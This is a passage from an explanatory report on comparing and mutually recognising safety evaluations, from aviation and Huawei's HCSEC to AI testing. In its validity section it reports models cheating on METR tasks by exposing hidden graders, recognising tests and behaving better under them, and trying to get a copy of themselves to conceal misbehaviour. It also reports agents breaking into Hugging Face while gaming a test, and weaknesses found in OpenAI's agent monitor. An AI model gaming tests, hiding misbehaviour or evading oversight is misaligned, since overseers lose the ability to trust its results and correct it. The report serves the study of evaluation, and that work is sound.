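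The previous arrangement, from 2000, recognised certificates up to EAL 4, which is more than members have to accept now. They reduced the requirement because they wanted results that any approved laboratory could reproduce, and deeper examinations depend more on the evaluators' skill and judgement. A smaller group of European countries recognised more demanding certificates from each other, up to the highest levels for some products such as smart cards. The European Union has since created its own Common Criteria scheme, and CSEC, the Swedish certification body, has published procedures for using it alongside the worldwide arrangement.

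A government can also refuse to recognise a certificate for a product that will protect classified information. This exemption makes sense, because a foreign laboratory might miss a weakness or hide one so its own government could use it. But it means the arrangement does not bind governments where a mistake would be most dangerous. An AI agreement with a similar exemption might cover tests of whether a chatbot gives rude answers, and leave each government to repeat the tests for hacking or weapons.

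### The 737 MAX

Aviation authorities went further than chemical regulators by relying on each other's verdicts as well as each other's data. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it after examining selected parts of the design. EASA relied on the FAA for much of the rest, and the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

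The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Other authorities stopped relying on the FAA's verdict within days of the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and EASA did so on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for doing the same. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing new evidence from the wreckage and satellite data. The United States and China were in the middle of a trade war, so American officials could have suspected China's motives, but they would have had much less reason to suspect those of EASA, Canada and Australia.

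EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself, without delegating any of the work. It also insisted on a proper understanding of the accidents, adequate training for pilots and a design review that went well beyond MCAS. Its staff examined the wider flight control system and how crews would cope if sensors failed. They tried the revised software in simulators, and in September 2020 EASA's own pilots flew the aircraft from Vancouver.

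The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021 with some conditions of its own. For example, it allowed pilots to switch off a stall warning that shakes the control column, because a false alarm could distract them. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

EASA could withdraw its acceptance in two days because it had kept the legal power to ground an aircraft. Replacing the FAA's work with its own took 22 months, even though EASA already had engineers and test pilots. An authority without its own engineers and test pilots could have grounded the aircraft just as quickly, but would then have had to wait for someone else to decide when it was safe.

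The FAA also invited nine other authorities, including China's, to join it and NASA in reviewing how it had certified the aircraft. They reported in October 2019 that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents, and that the FAA knew too little about it. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Authorities around the world had accepted a certification based partly on what Boeing chose to reveal, and their agreement had given passengers no extra protection.

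### The Huawei centre

Britain tried a different arrangement for telephone networks, in which the Chinese company Huawei paid for a British-supervised laboratory to look for faults in Huawei's equipment.

British phone companies had been buying Huawei equipment since the 2000s, and officials worried that the Chinese government could use it to spy on the country or disrupt its networks. Huawei agreed in 2010 to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), Fortune (2019) reports. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 annual report describes it as a facility in Banbury, near Oxford, belonging to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed British security clearance.

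In 2013 a committee of British MPs and peers objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the centre but created an Oversight Board in 2014. The board's chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. Other members came from government departments and phone companies.

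The NCSC checked whether the centre's staff were competent, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether they could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. According to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, the board's 2020 report said that the NCSC had found the staff's technical ability improved and that the auditors had no major concern about independence.

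Under the arrangement, Huawei let the centre's engineers read its source code, the instructions its programmers had written. The British government could not have got this code by buying a router and taking it apart.

#### Code that did not match

Equipment runs binary files, which are long strings of ones and zeros that people cannot easily read. A program called a compiler produces them from source code. The engineers in Banbury inspected source code, but the phone companies installed binary files that Huawei had built. If Huawei had added something to the binary files, reading the source code would not have revealed it.

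The obvious check is to compile the inspected code and compare the result with the installed file. If the two match, which the board calls "binary equivalence", the inspected code is very probably the code in use. But the files can differ even when the company has supplied the genuine code. A compiler may write the date or a folder name into the file, and another version of the compiler may arrange the same instructions differently. Engineers can allow for such differences if they know exactly how the company built the file.

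Huawei's process for building its software was too complicated and poorly controlled for that. When the engineers found a difference, it might have been a date or a hidden function, and working out which could take a long time. The board said in 2019 that it still could not be confident that the centre had inspected the code British networks were running. It had no evidence that Huawei had substituted anything, but could not rule it out.

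A match would also have applied to only one version. Huawei regularly updated its software, so the engineers would have had to repeat the check for each update. (Testers have a similar problem in proving which AI model they examined, as the section on validity explains.)

#### What the board reported

The board first warned in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance about the security of Huawei's equipment. In March 2019 it reported "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering and security, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). In one version of the software for mobile phone masts, the centre had found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption program. A company with so many copies may easily miss one when fixing a flaw in the program. Fortune reports that attackers could have used some of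 the defects to stop networks working.

The board did not believe that Chinese government interference caused the defects. This conclusion is fairly persuasive, because a British intelligence official led the board and the United States was pressing Britain to exclude Huawei. The harsh findings about Huawei's engineering are credible for a similar reason, since Huawei paid the people who found the defects.

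Huawei's chairman at the time, Guo Ping, went further and claimed that the report confirmed that the company's equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in built deliberately (Huawei (2019)). The board had said only that it did not blame the Chinese government for the defects the centre had found. The board could not have ruled out backdoors, because it was unsure which code the networks were running and because a backdoor can look like an ordinary programming mistake.

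Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argues more convincingly that finding these problems showed the centre was working properly. The centre was good at finding faults, but it had no power to make Huawei write better software. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion on improvements. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress during 2020 on matching source code to binary files and on several other specific problems. It also said that the centre was still finding problems and that software quality had not improved overall.

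#### Why Britain banned Huawei

The British government did not ban Huawei when it received the damaging reports of 2018 and 2019. Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019) says British officials were reported to believe in February 2019 that they could manage the risks. In January 2020, knowing about the defects and the mismatched code, the government decided to bar Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the new 5G mobile networks but let it supply up to 35% of the rest.

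In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to computer chips made with American technology. The NCSC advised that Huawei would have to use different chips and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risks. In July the British government banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

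The American sanctions were therefore the immediate reason for the ban. They may also have been convenient, because the government could point to new chips instead of admitting that its allies and its own MPs had forced it to change its mind. Washington had pressed for a ban long before it imposed the sanctions, 38 MPs from the governing party had rebelled over Huawei in March, and relations with China had worsened over Hong Kong and the pandemic.

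The centre's work still affected the decision. British officials had thought the risks manageable in large part because the centre had spent years inspecting Huawei's products, and different chips would have made some of that knowledge useless. The board's doubts about Huawei's engineering also gave officials little reason to expect the switch to new chips to go smoothly. But if the centre had found Huawei's software excellent, the sanctions and the political pressure would have been the same, and the government would probably still have banned Huawei.

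The board's next report did not come out until September 2020, two months after the ban. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* attributes the delay to the pandemic and the work needed to analyse the American sanctions.

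## Validity: why AI test results are hard to rely on

The engineers who inspected Huawei's software could not be sure that the code they were given was the code in use, but they could recognise a fault when they saw one, which AI testers often cannot do. Competent teams can give the same model the same questions and get very different scores, each of which may be correct for the conditions that produced it. A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures, and with AI models this depends on choices that a headline score does not show.

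### The software around the model

To have a model play a game or attack a network, testers connect it to software called a harness. The harness passes information to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still access.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation that runs the test, ARC Prize, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. Its "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives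 scores for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's set-up than at maximum effort in the standard one.

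OpenAI had explained the likely cause two months earlier, when its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize, which had no such interest, later measured an even larger effect with Astra.

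Both harnesses are reasonable. The standard one compares models under equal conditions, and the adapter measures what a model can do with its maker's tools. But comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

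When a test looks for a dangerous ability, the highest score matters most, because one successful run proves that the model has the ability, while a failed run may only mean that the tester chose poor settings. A company that has to delay any model scoring above a danger threshold would gain from a weak harness, just as OpenAI gained from a strong one when the test was a puzzle game. A government that reads in a rival's report that a model failed needs to know how hard the tester tried to make it succeed.

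### What counts as a success

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its usual harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts:

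| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates are so far apart because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. Suppose a model attempts five 16-hour tasks, solves two legitimately, cheats on two and fails one. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 40%, which puts its horizon below 16 hours. The rate rises to 67% if the tester excludes the tasks it cheated on, and to 80% if cheating counts as success. Both of these higher rates put the horizon above 16 hours, but METR has hardly any tasks long enough to measure how far above.

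METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion is sensible, but it relies partly on the tested company's own figures.

The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer thinking of giving the model a programmer's job should count cheating as failure. A government worried about hacking has good reason to count at least some of it as success, because getting at files the tester meant to hide is a form of hacking. Two rival governments would have to agree on the rule before they saw the results, since afterwards each could pick the figure that suited it.

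Scoring a model's behaviour involves even more judgement. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests in which government institutes from several countries gave AI agents tasks involving fraud and private information. (An agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser.) The agent called Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B passed 23%. Some of the tasks were harmless, and an agent failed those if it refused them or could not work the tools, so Model A's 54% failure rate does not measure how often it did something harmful.

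A model can also seem safe because it is incompetent. Some tasks contained a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent had to read. Model B resisted these instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that examined the Farsi results suspected it was simply worse at following them. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

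AI models also marked the agents' work, and people checked the marks. One AI judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the human reviewers. In one case, a judge noted that an agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". If American and Chinese testers shared an AI judge to be even-handed, it might still apply different standards in English and Chinese.

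### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. An AI model can behave differently under test even if nobody has programmed it to, because it may infer that its instructions and surroundings are artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to avoid these actions, their rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often included statements that it was probably being tested. When the researchers varied the model's awareness of being tested, it took fewer covert actions when it suspected a test than when it did not.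 They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

The measured rate of bad behaviour is

m = a × r_test + (1 − a) × r_real,

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises, r_test is how often it misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and r_real is how often it misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose r_test is 1% and r_real is 10%. A model that recognises 80% of tests will misbehave in 2.8% of them. If its successor recognises 95%, the figure falls to about 1.5%. The successor looks almost twice as safe, though both would misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

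Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that invented a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number. It called this an "exercise" and warned against doing such things irresponsibly. An agent that believed the request was real might have refused. In the English-language tests, the testers noticed at least two cases of such awareness in Model A and at least five in Model B, out of 156 tasks each. These counts include only cases where the agent's output revealed this awareness.

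METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate. OpenAI told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI to catch. METR says it might worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

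If a model can distinguish tests from real use, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, much like the clean sample that a guilty party can always hand over in the earlier example. More realistic tests would help, and so would monitoring models in ordinary use. Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests after measuring its cars' emissions on the road. But the records of an AI model's ordinary use belong to the company, so outsiders need its permission to see them.

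### Published questions and secret questions

A company can train its model on published test questions, either deliberately or because the questions appear on web pages it collects. The model may then do well by remembering answers. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair or even correct.

CAISI used both kinds to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Besides PortBench, its secret programming test, it used an unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize. DeepSeek's model scored 46% on the puzzles and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 63%. Opus led by 16 or 17 points on both secret tests, but by no more than five on most of the others, and DeepSeek's model led on some. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained on published questions. But Opus also led by 14 points on a set of hacking tasks that CAISI does not class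 as secret, so DeepSeek's model may simply be weaker at certain kinds of work, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a model that runs only on its maker's computers, testers have to send the questions to those computers. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's model itself.

FrontierMath has had problems with both secrecy and accuracy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept almost all of them unpublished. That December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train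 on this material, but the agreement was only verbal. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke it, but a competitor had no way to check.

In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest group went from 50 problems to 43. Companies had been quoting FrontierMath scores for more than a year by then, and few outsiders could have spotted the errors because they could not read the problems.

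With published tests, outsiders can find such mistakes themselves. Seah and colleagues examined why two models failed tasks in a public set of 79 hacking tasks. One task told the model to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task every time, probably because the test computer could not reach a file on the internet. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The scores probably understate what the models could do, although not every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, since a more capable model might have found a way round the faults.

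A tester can ease the dilemma by publishing questions once it has finished using them, so that outsiders can check them. This requires a steady supply of new questions, and by the time outsiders find an error, somebody may already have acted on the result.

### Which model did they test?

A result applies to one version of a model with particular safeguards, tools and settings. METR, for example, received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, but the public could use only the final version. A test estimates what a customer could do with the model if the safeguards are on, or what a thief or a careless employee could do if they are off.

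An AI test result may not apply to the model later sold under the same name. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch tested the version that went on sale in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power, and the two tests covered different selections of problems. The company also confirmed that the model on sale was not the one that had produced the December results, so anyone who bought o3 because of those results was relying on a test of a different model.

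Testers can deal with part of this problem for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They can publish their results with a cryptographic hash of the parameter file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A customer who gets the same code from their own copy has the same parameters. But the company that hosts the model may compress the parameters to save money, add instructions or connect new tools, any of which can change how the model behaves.

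With a closed model, testers see only the answers that come back from the company's computers. They can ask the public version the same questions later, but answers vary from one attempt to the next, and a company may update its model without telling anyone. This is Huawei's binary problem again, except that the testers do not have the source code either. (Some processors can prove which program they are running, an idea that the section on proposals takes up.)

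### Allied institutes compare their results

Several governments have tried testing models together to find out how much such choices matter. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results:

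| Team | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |

On mathematics, the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number in different ways. Singapore's score rose by more than six points once the teams had resolved these differences.

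The reading scores differed because of the prompts. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others used basic ones. The scoring formula for laboratory proficiency tests gives a sense of how large the difference is. Even after doubling both margins of error, to be cautious, the comparison between the American and British results is

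E_n = (82.7 − 73.3) / √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 9.4.

When two laboratories measure the same thing, the score comparing their results should normally fall between −1 and 1. Both teams were competent, but their margins of error cover chance variation from using a limited number of questions, not the effect of the choice of prompt. Adding questions would not correct for the prompt, just as recording more Soviet explosions could not correct the wrong constant for the rock. The institutes suggested reporting the range of test scores from different prompts and agreeing on methods before testing.

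The next exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

The same group then ran the tests of AI agents described above. For the fraud and privacy tasks, Singapore ran the main tests in nine languages, and specialists from the other countries translated the tasks and judged the results. This made good use of native speakers, but it is weak evidence about whether separate teams would get the same answer, because the countries mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. The main results also came from a single run in each language, and a difference of two percentage points was only about three tasks.

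To test hacking ability, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models ten times on each task and changed one setting at a time. The choice of task set mattered most. Changing the prompt, removing one of the tools or doubling the amount of text the models could process made no significant difference. That contrasts with the reading test of 2024, so testers cannot assume that a setting which matters in one test will matter in another. Their report contradicts itself about "temperature", the setting for how random a model's output is. The statistical analysis found that Model E did worse at high temperatures, but the summary attributes this to Model F.

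The teams used American software from CAISI to run one set of hacking tasks, even though the United States did not take part. But all the participants in these exercises were friendly governments, and they resolved their disagreements by exchanging code and full records. Rivals would have to do the same, which would show each side how well the other could test and reveal any secret test questions.

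### American and Chinese tests of each other's models

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. Its report on DeepSeek that month covered jailbreaks and other problems. NIST says agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. President Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to look for foreign influence in Chinese models. The report's key findings give no matching figure for American government narratives. The comparison may be accurate, but a Chinese reader could fairly object to what CAISI chose to measure.

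In its next report, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of this. The report also includes results that favour the rival, such as Kimi's score of 93.1% on one mathematics contest, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

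In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the strongest models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The same month Artificial Analysis (2026), a private company that compares models, rated Kimi K3's general intelligence as similar to that of the American models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and placed it first on a test of automating office work. The two assessments can both be right, because a model may be close to the leaders at office work and well behind them at hacking. A government judging whether the model is dangerous therefore needs a different test from a company deciding whether to buy it.

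Politics can also affect which results the public sees and when. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. Readers in China therefore cannot assume that CAISI's published reports are a fair sample of its work.

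The Chinese ForesightSafety Bench tested both American and Chinese models and ranked Claude first. Other Chinese findings have been harsher. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the China National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. She gives no technical details, so her account does not show whether this was a deliberate way in or an ordinary flaw. Alibaba acted on a report from its own country, so the ban is not a case of accepting a rival's result.

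The American and Chinese governments have argued more about copying than about test scores. After Kimi K3 came out, American officials accused Moonshot of "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers, and the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and said that companies in both countries widely use the technique, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry was responding to that accusation, not to the finding that Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking.

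Open weights at least let a rival check such findings. Two researchers argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are a promising area for American and Chinese cooperation, because experts anywhere can examine them without "blind trust" or special arrangements between countries. A laboratory in Beijing could rerun CAISI's published tests on DeepSeek's models, and one in Washington could do the same for a Chinese test of Llama. Each would still need the original test's prompts, harness and scoring rules to get a comparable result. But anyone who can download a model to test it can also modify it for harmful uses.

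Before a model's weights are public, even a government may have to test it with whatever access it can get. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had released it as a service but not yet as a download, and the way the company hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

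## Access and independence: outside evaluators inside AI companies

A company that keeps a model's parameters private also decides what outsiders can test. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let a few outsiders work inside their companies, with access meant to be close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators can examine things that someone sending questions to a public model never sees. But all of their access depends on the company's permission, so readers need to know how much the evaluators saw and how freely they could report it.

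Access covers the models (including unreleased ones), their training records, the code around them, the people who built them, and enough time to use all this. Independence depends on who pays the testers, who governs their organisation, who picks the individual testers and who controls what they publish. Testers can meet some of these conditions and not others. Staff at Huawei's centre in Banbury, for example, could read the company's source code, but the company funded the centre.

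METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need companies' fees, but it still needs a company's permission to see anything unpublished.

### Competitors test each other

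In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misalignment (behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend). Neither company gave the other much access. Both tested models that were already on sale, using the public API, and each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic could not use any test that required the models' private reasoning. OpenAI could see slightly more, since its report quotes passages of Claude's reasoning.

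At Anthropic, one copy of Claude played users in thousands of simulated conversations, and another scored the replies, usually without being told which model had written them. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave more help with harmful requests, such as planning attacks. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The results for o4-mini are less clear, because the summary describes it favorably along with o3, but a later passage groups it with the weaker models on misuse.

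OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. But OpenAI had built those tests from conversations in which its own models had failed, which gave Claude an advantage. Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario the gap disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. On hard factual questions, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up.

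Each company published findings that favoured its competitor, which makes those findings easier to believe. Both warned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models better than the other's.

OpenAI said Anthropic's tests reinforced what it had already found internally and matched its existing research priorities. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released in early August, before either report was public. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and improved its testing tools. Neither company named a release it had delayed or a safeguard it had changed because of the other's results. Both would probably have made the same decisions anyway, so the exercise is weak evidence that competitors accept each other's findings.

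### How more access can bring more dependence

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, OpenAI gave it much more access than Anthropic had received. Besides the version without safeguards, METR got the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post because the company had shared sensitive information. METR had less access to the DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested, but it lists those tests as having "no company involvement" and needed no such approval to publish them.

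The post that OpenAI approved still reported Sol's frequent cheating. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI softened it, because they do not know what an earlier draft contained.

How much this matters depends on whether a reader can tell that something is missing. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious fault. An outsider using the public versions catches half of the faults and raises false alarms on 5% of the sound models. Of the outsider's 860 clean reports, 100 are wrong, or 11.6%. An embedded evaluator with the same false alarm rate catches 90% of the faults, so if it publishes freely, 20 of its 780 clean reports are wrong, or 2.6%.

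Now suppose the companies can secretly delete unfavourable findings, and do so half the time. Another 110 reports then look clean, including 90 on faulty models. The share of clean reports that are wrong rises to 12.4%, so the reader would have been slightly better off with the outsider.

If the evaluator can disclose that a company has removed something, the reader can set those 110 reports aside, and the remaining clean reports are again wrong only 2.6% of the time. In this example, 82% of the redacted reports concern faulty models, but a real redaction would be weaker evidence of a fault because companies also redact harmless trade secrets. The right to disclose and dispute redactions may still help a reader as much as a good deal of extra access.

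### The terms of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, investigated the incident together, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The magazine Mother Jones reports that the three researchers had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time or more people would have helped them more than additional documents.

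METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, testing the system that monitors the company's own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Apollo's are the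 most detailed.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from each organisation | Six | Six |
| Time | Three weeks | No end date reported | Four months |
| What they can use | Internal code and documents, some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data and records, selected staff |
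| Limits on access | Escorts, and devices that never left the building | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold items for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| What the public gets | A broad summary | METR's own assessments, without a company veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | OpenAI can remove sensitive information | Anthropic can remove information in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
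| Right to protest | None; the evaluators could not disclose redactions independently | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The pilot gave METR and Redwood about 30 working days between them, whereas six people from Apollo working full-time for four months would have about 500. Even that may be too little. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

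In the July pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a summary and could not tell what was missing. METR and Redwood agreed to this but said they expected more transparency in future. Anthropic's terms are much better in this respect because METR can call a redaction unjustified as long as it does not reveal the hidden information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions that Anthropic had already shown METR both the full and the redacted drafts of that report, so METR could see what the public version left out.

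Apollo has an unusual rule about interviews. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company ignored a warning during training, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule could prevent Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also lets the tested company block statements from its own staff that Apollo can't establish another way.

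OpenAI's other three agreements are different again:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed in October. The two also intend to repeat the test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research lab, can use only the models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved in advance, and can talk only to researchers it has approved.
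- Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that it values its independence, but a firm that might still receive such an offer has some reason to stay on good terms.

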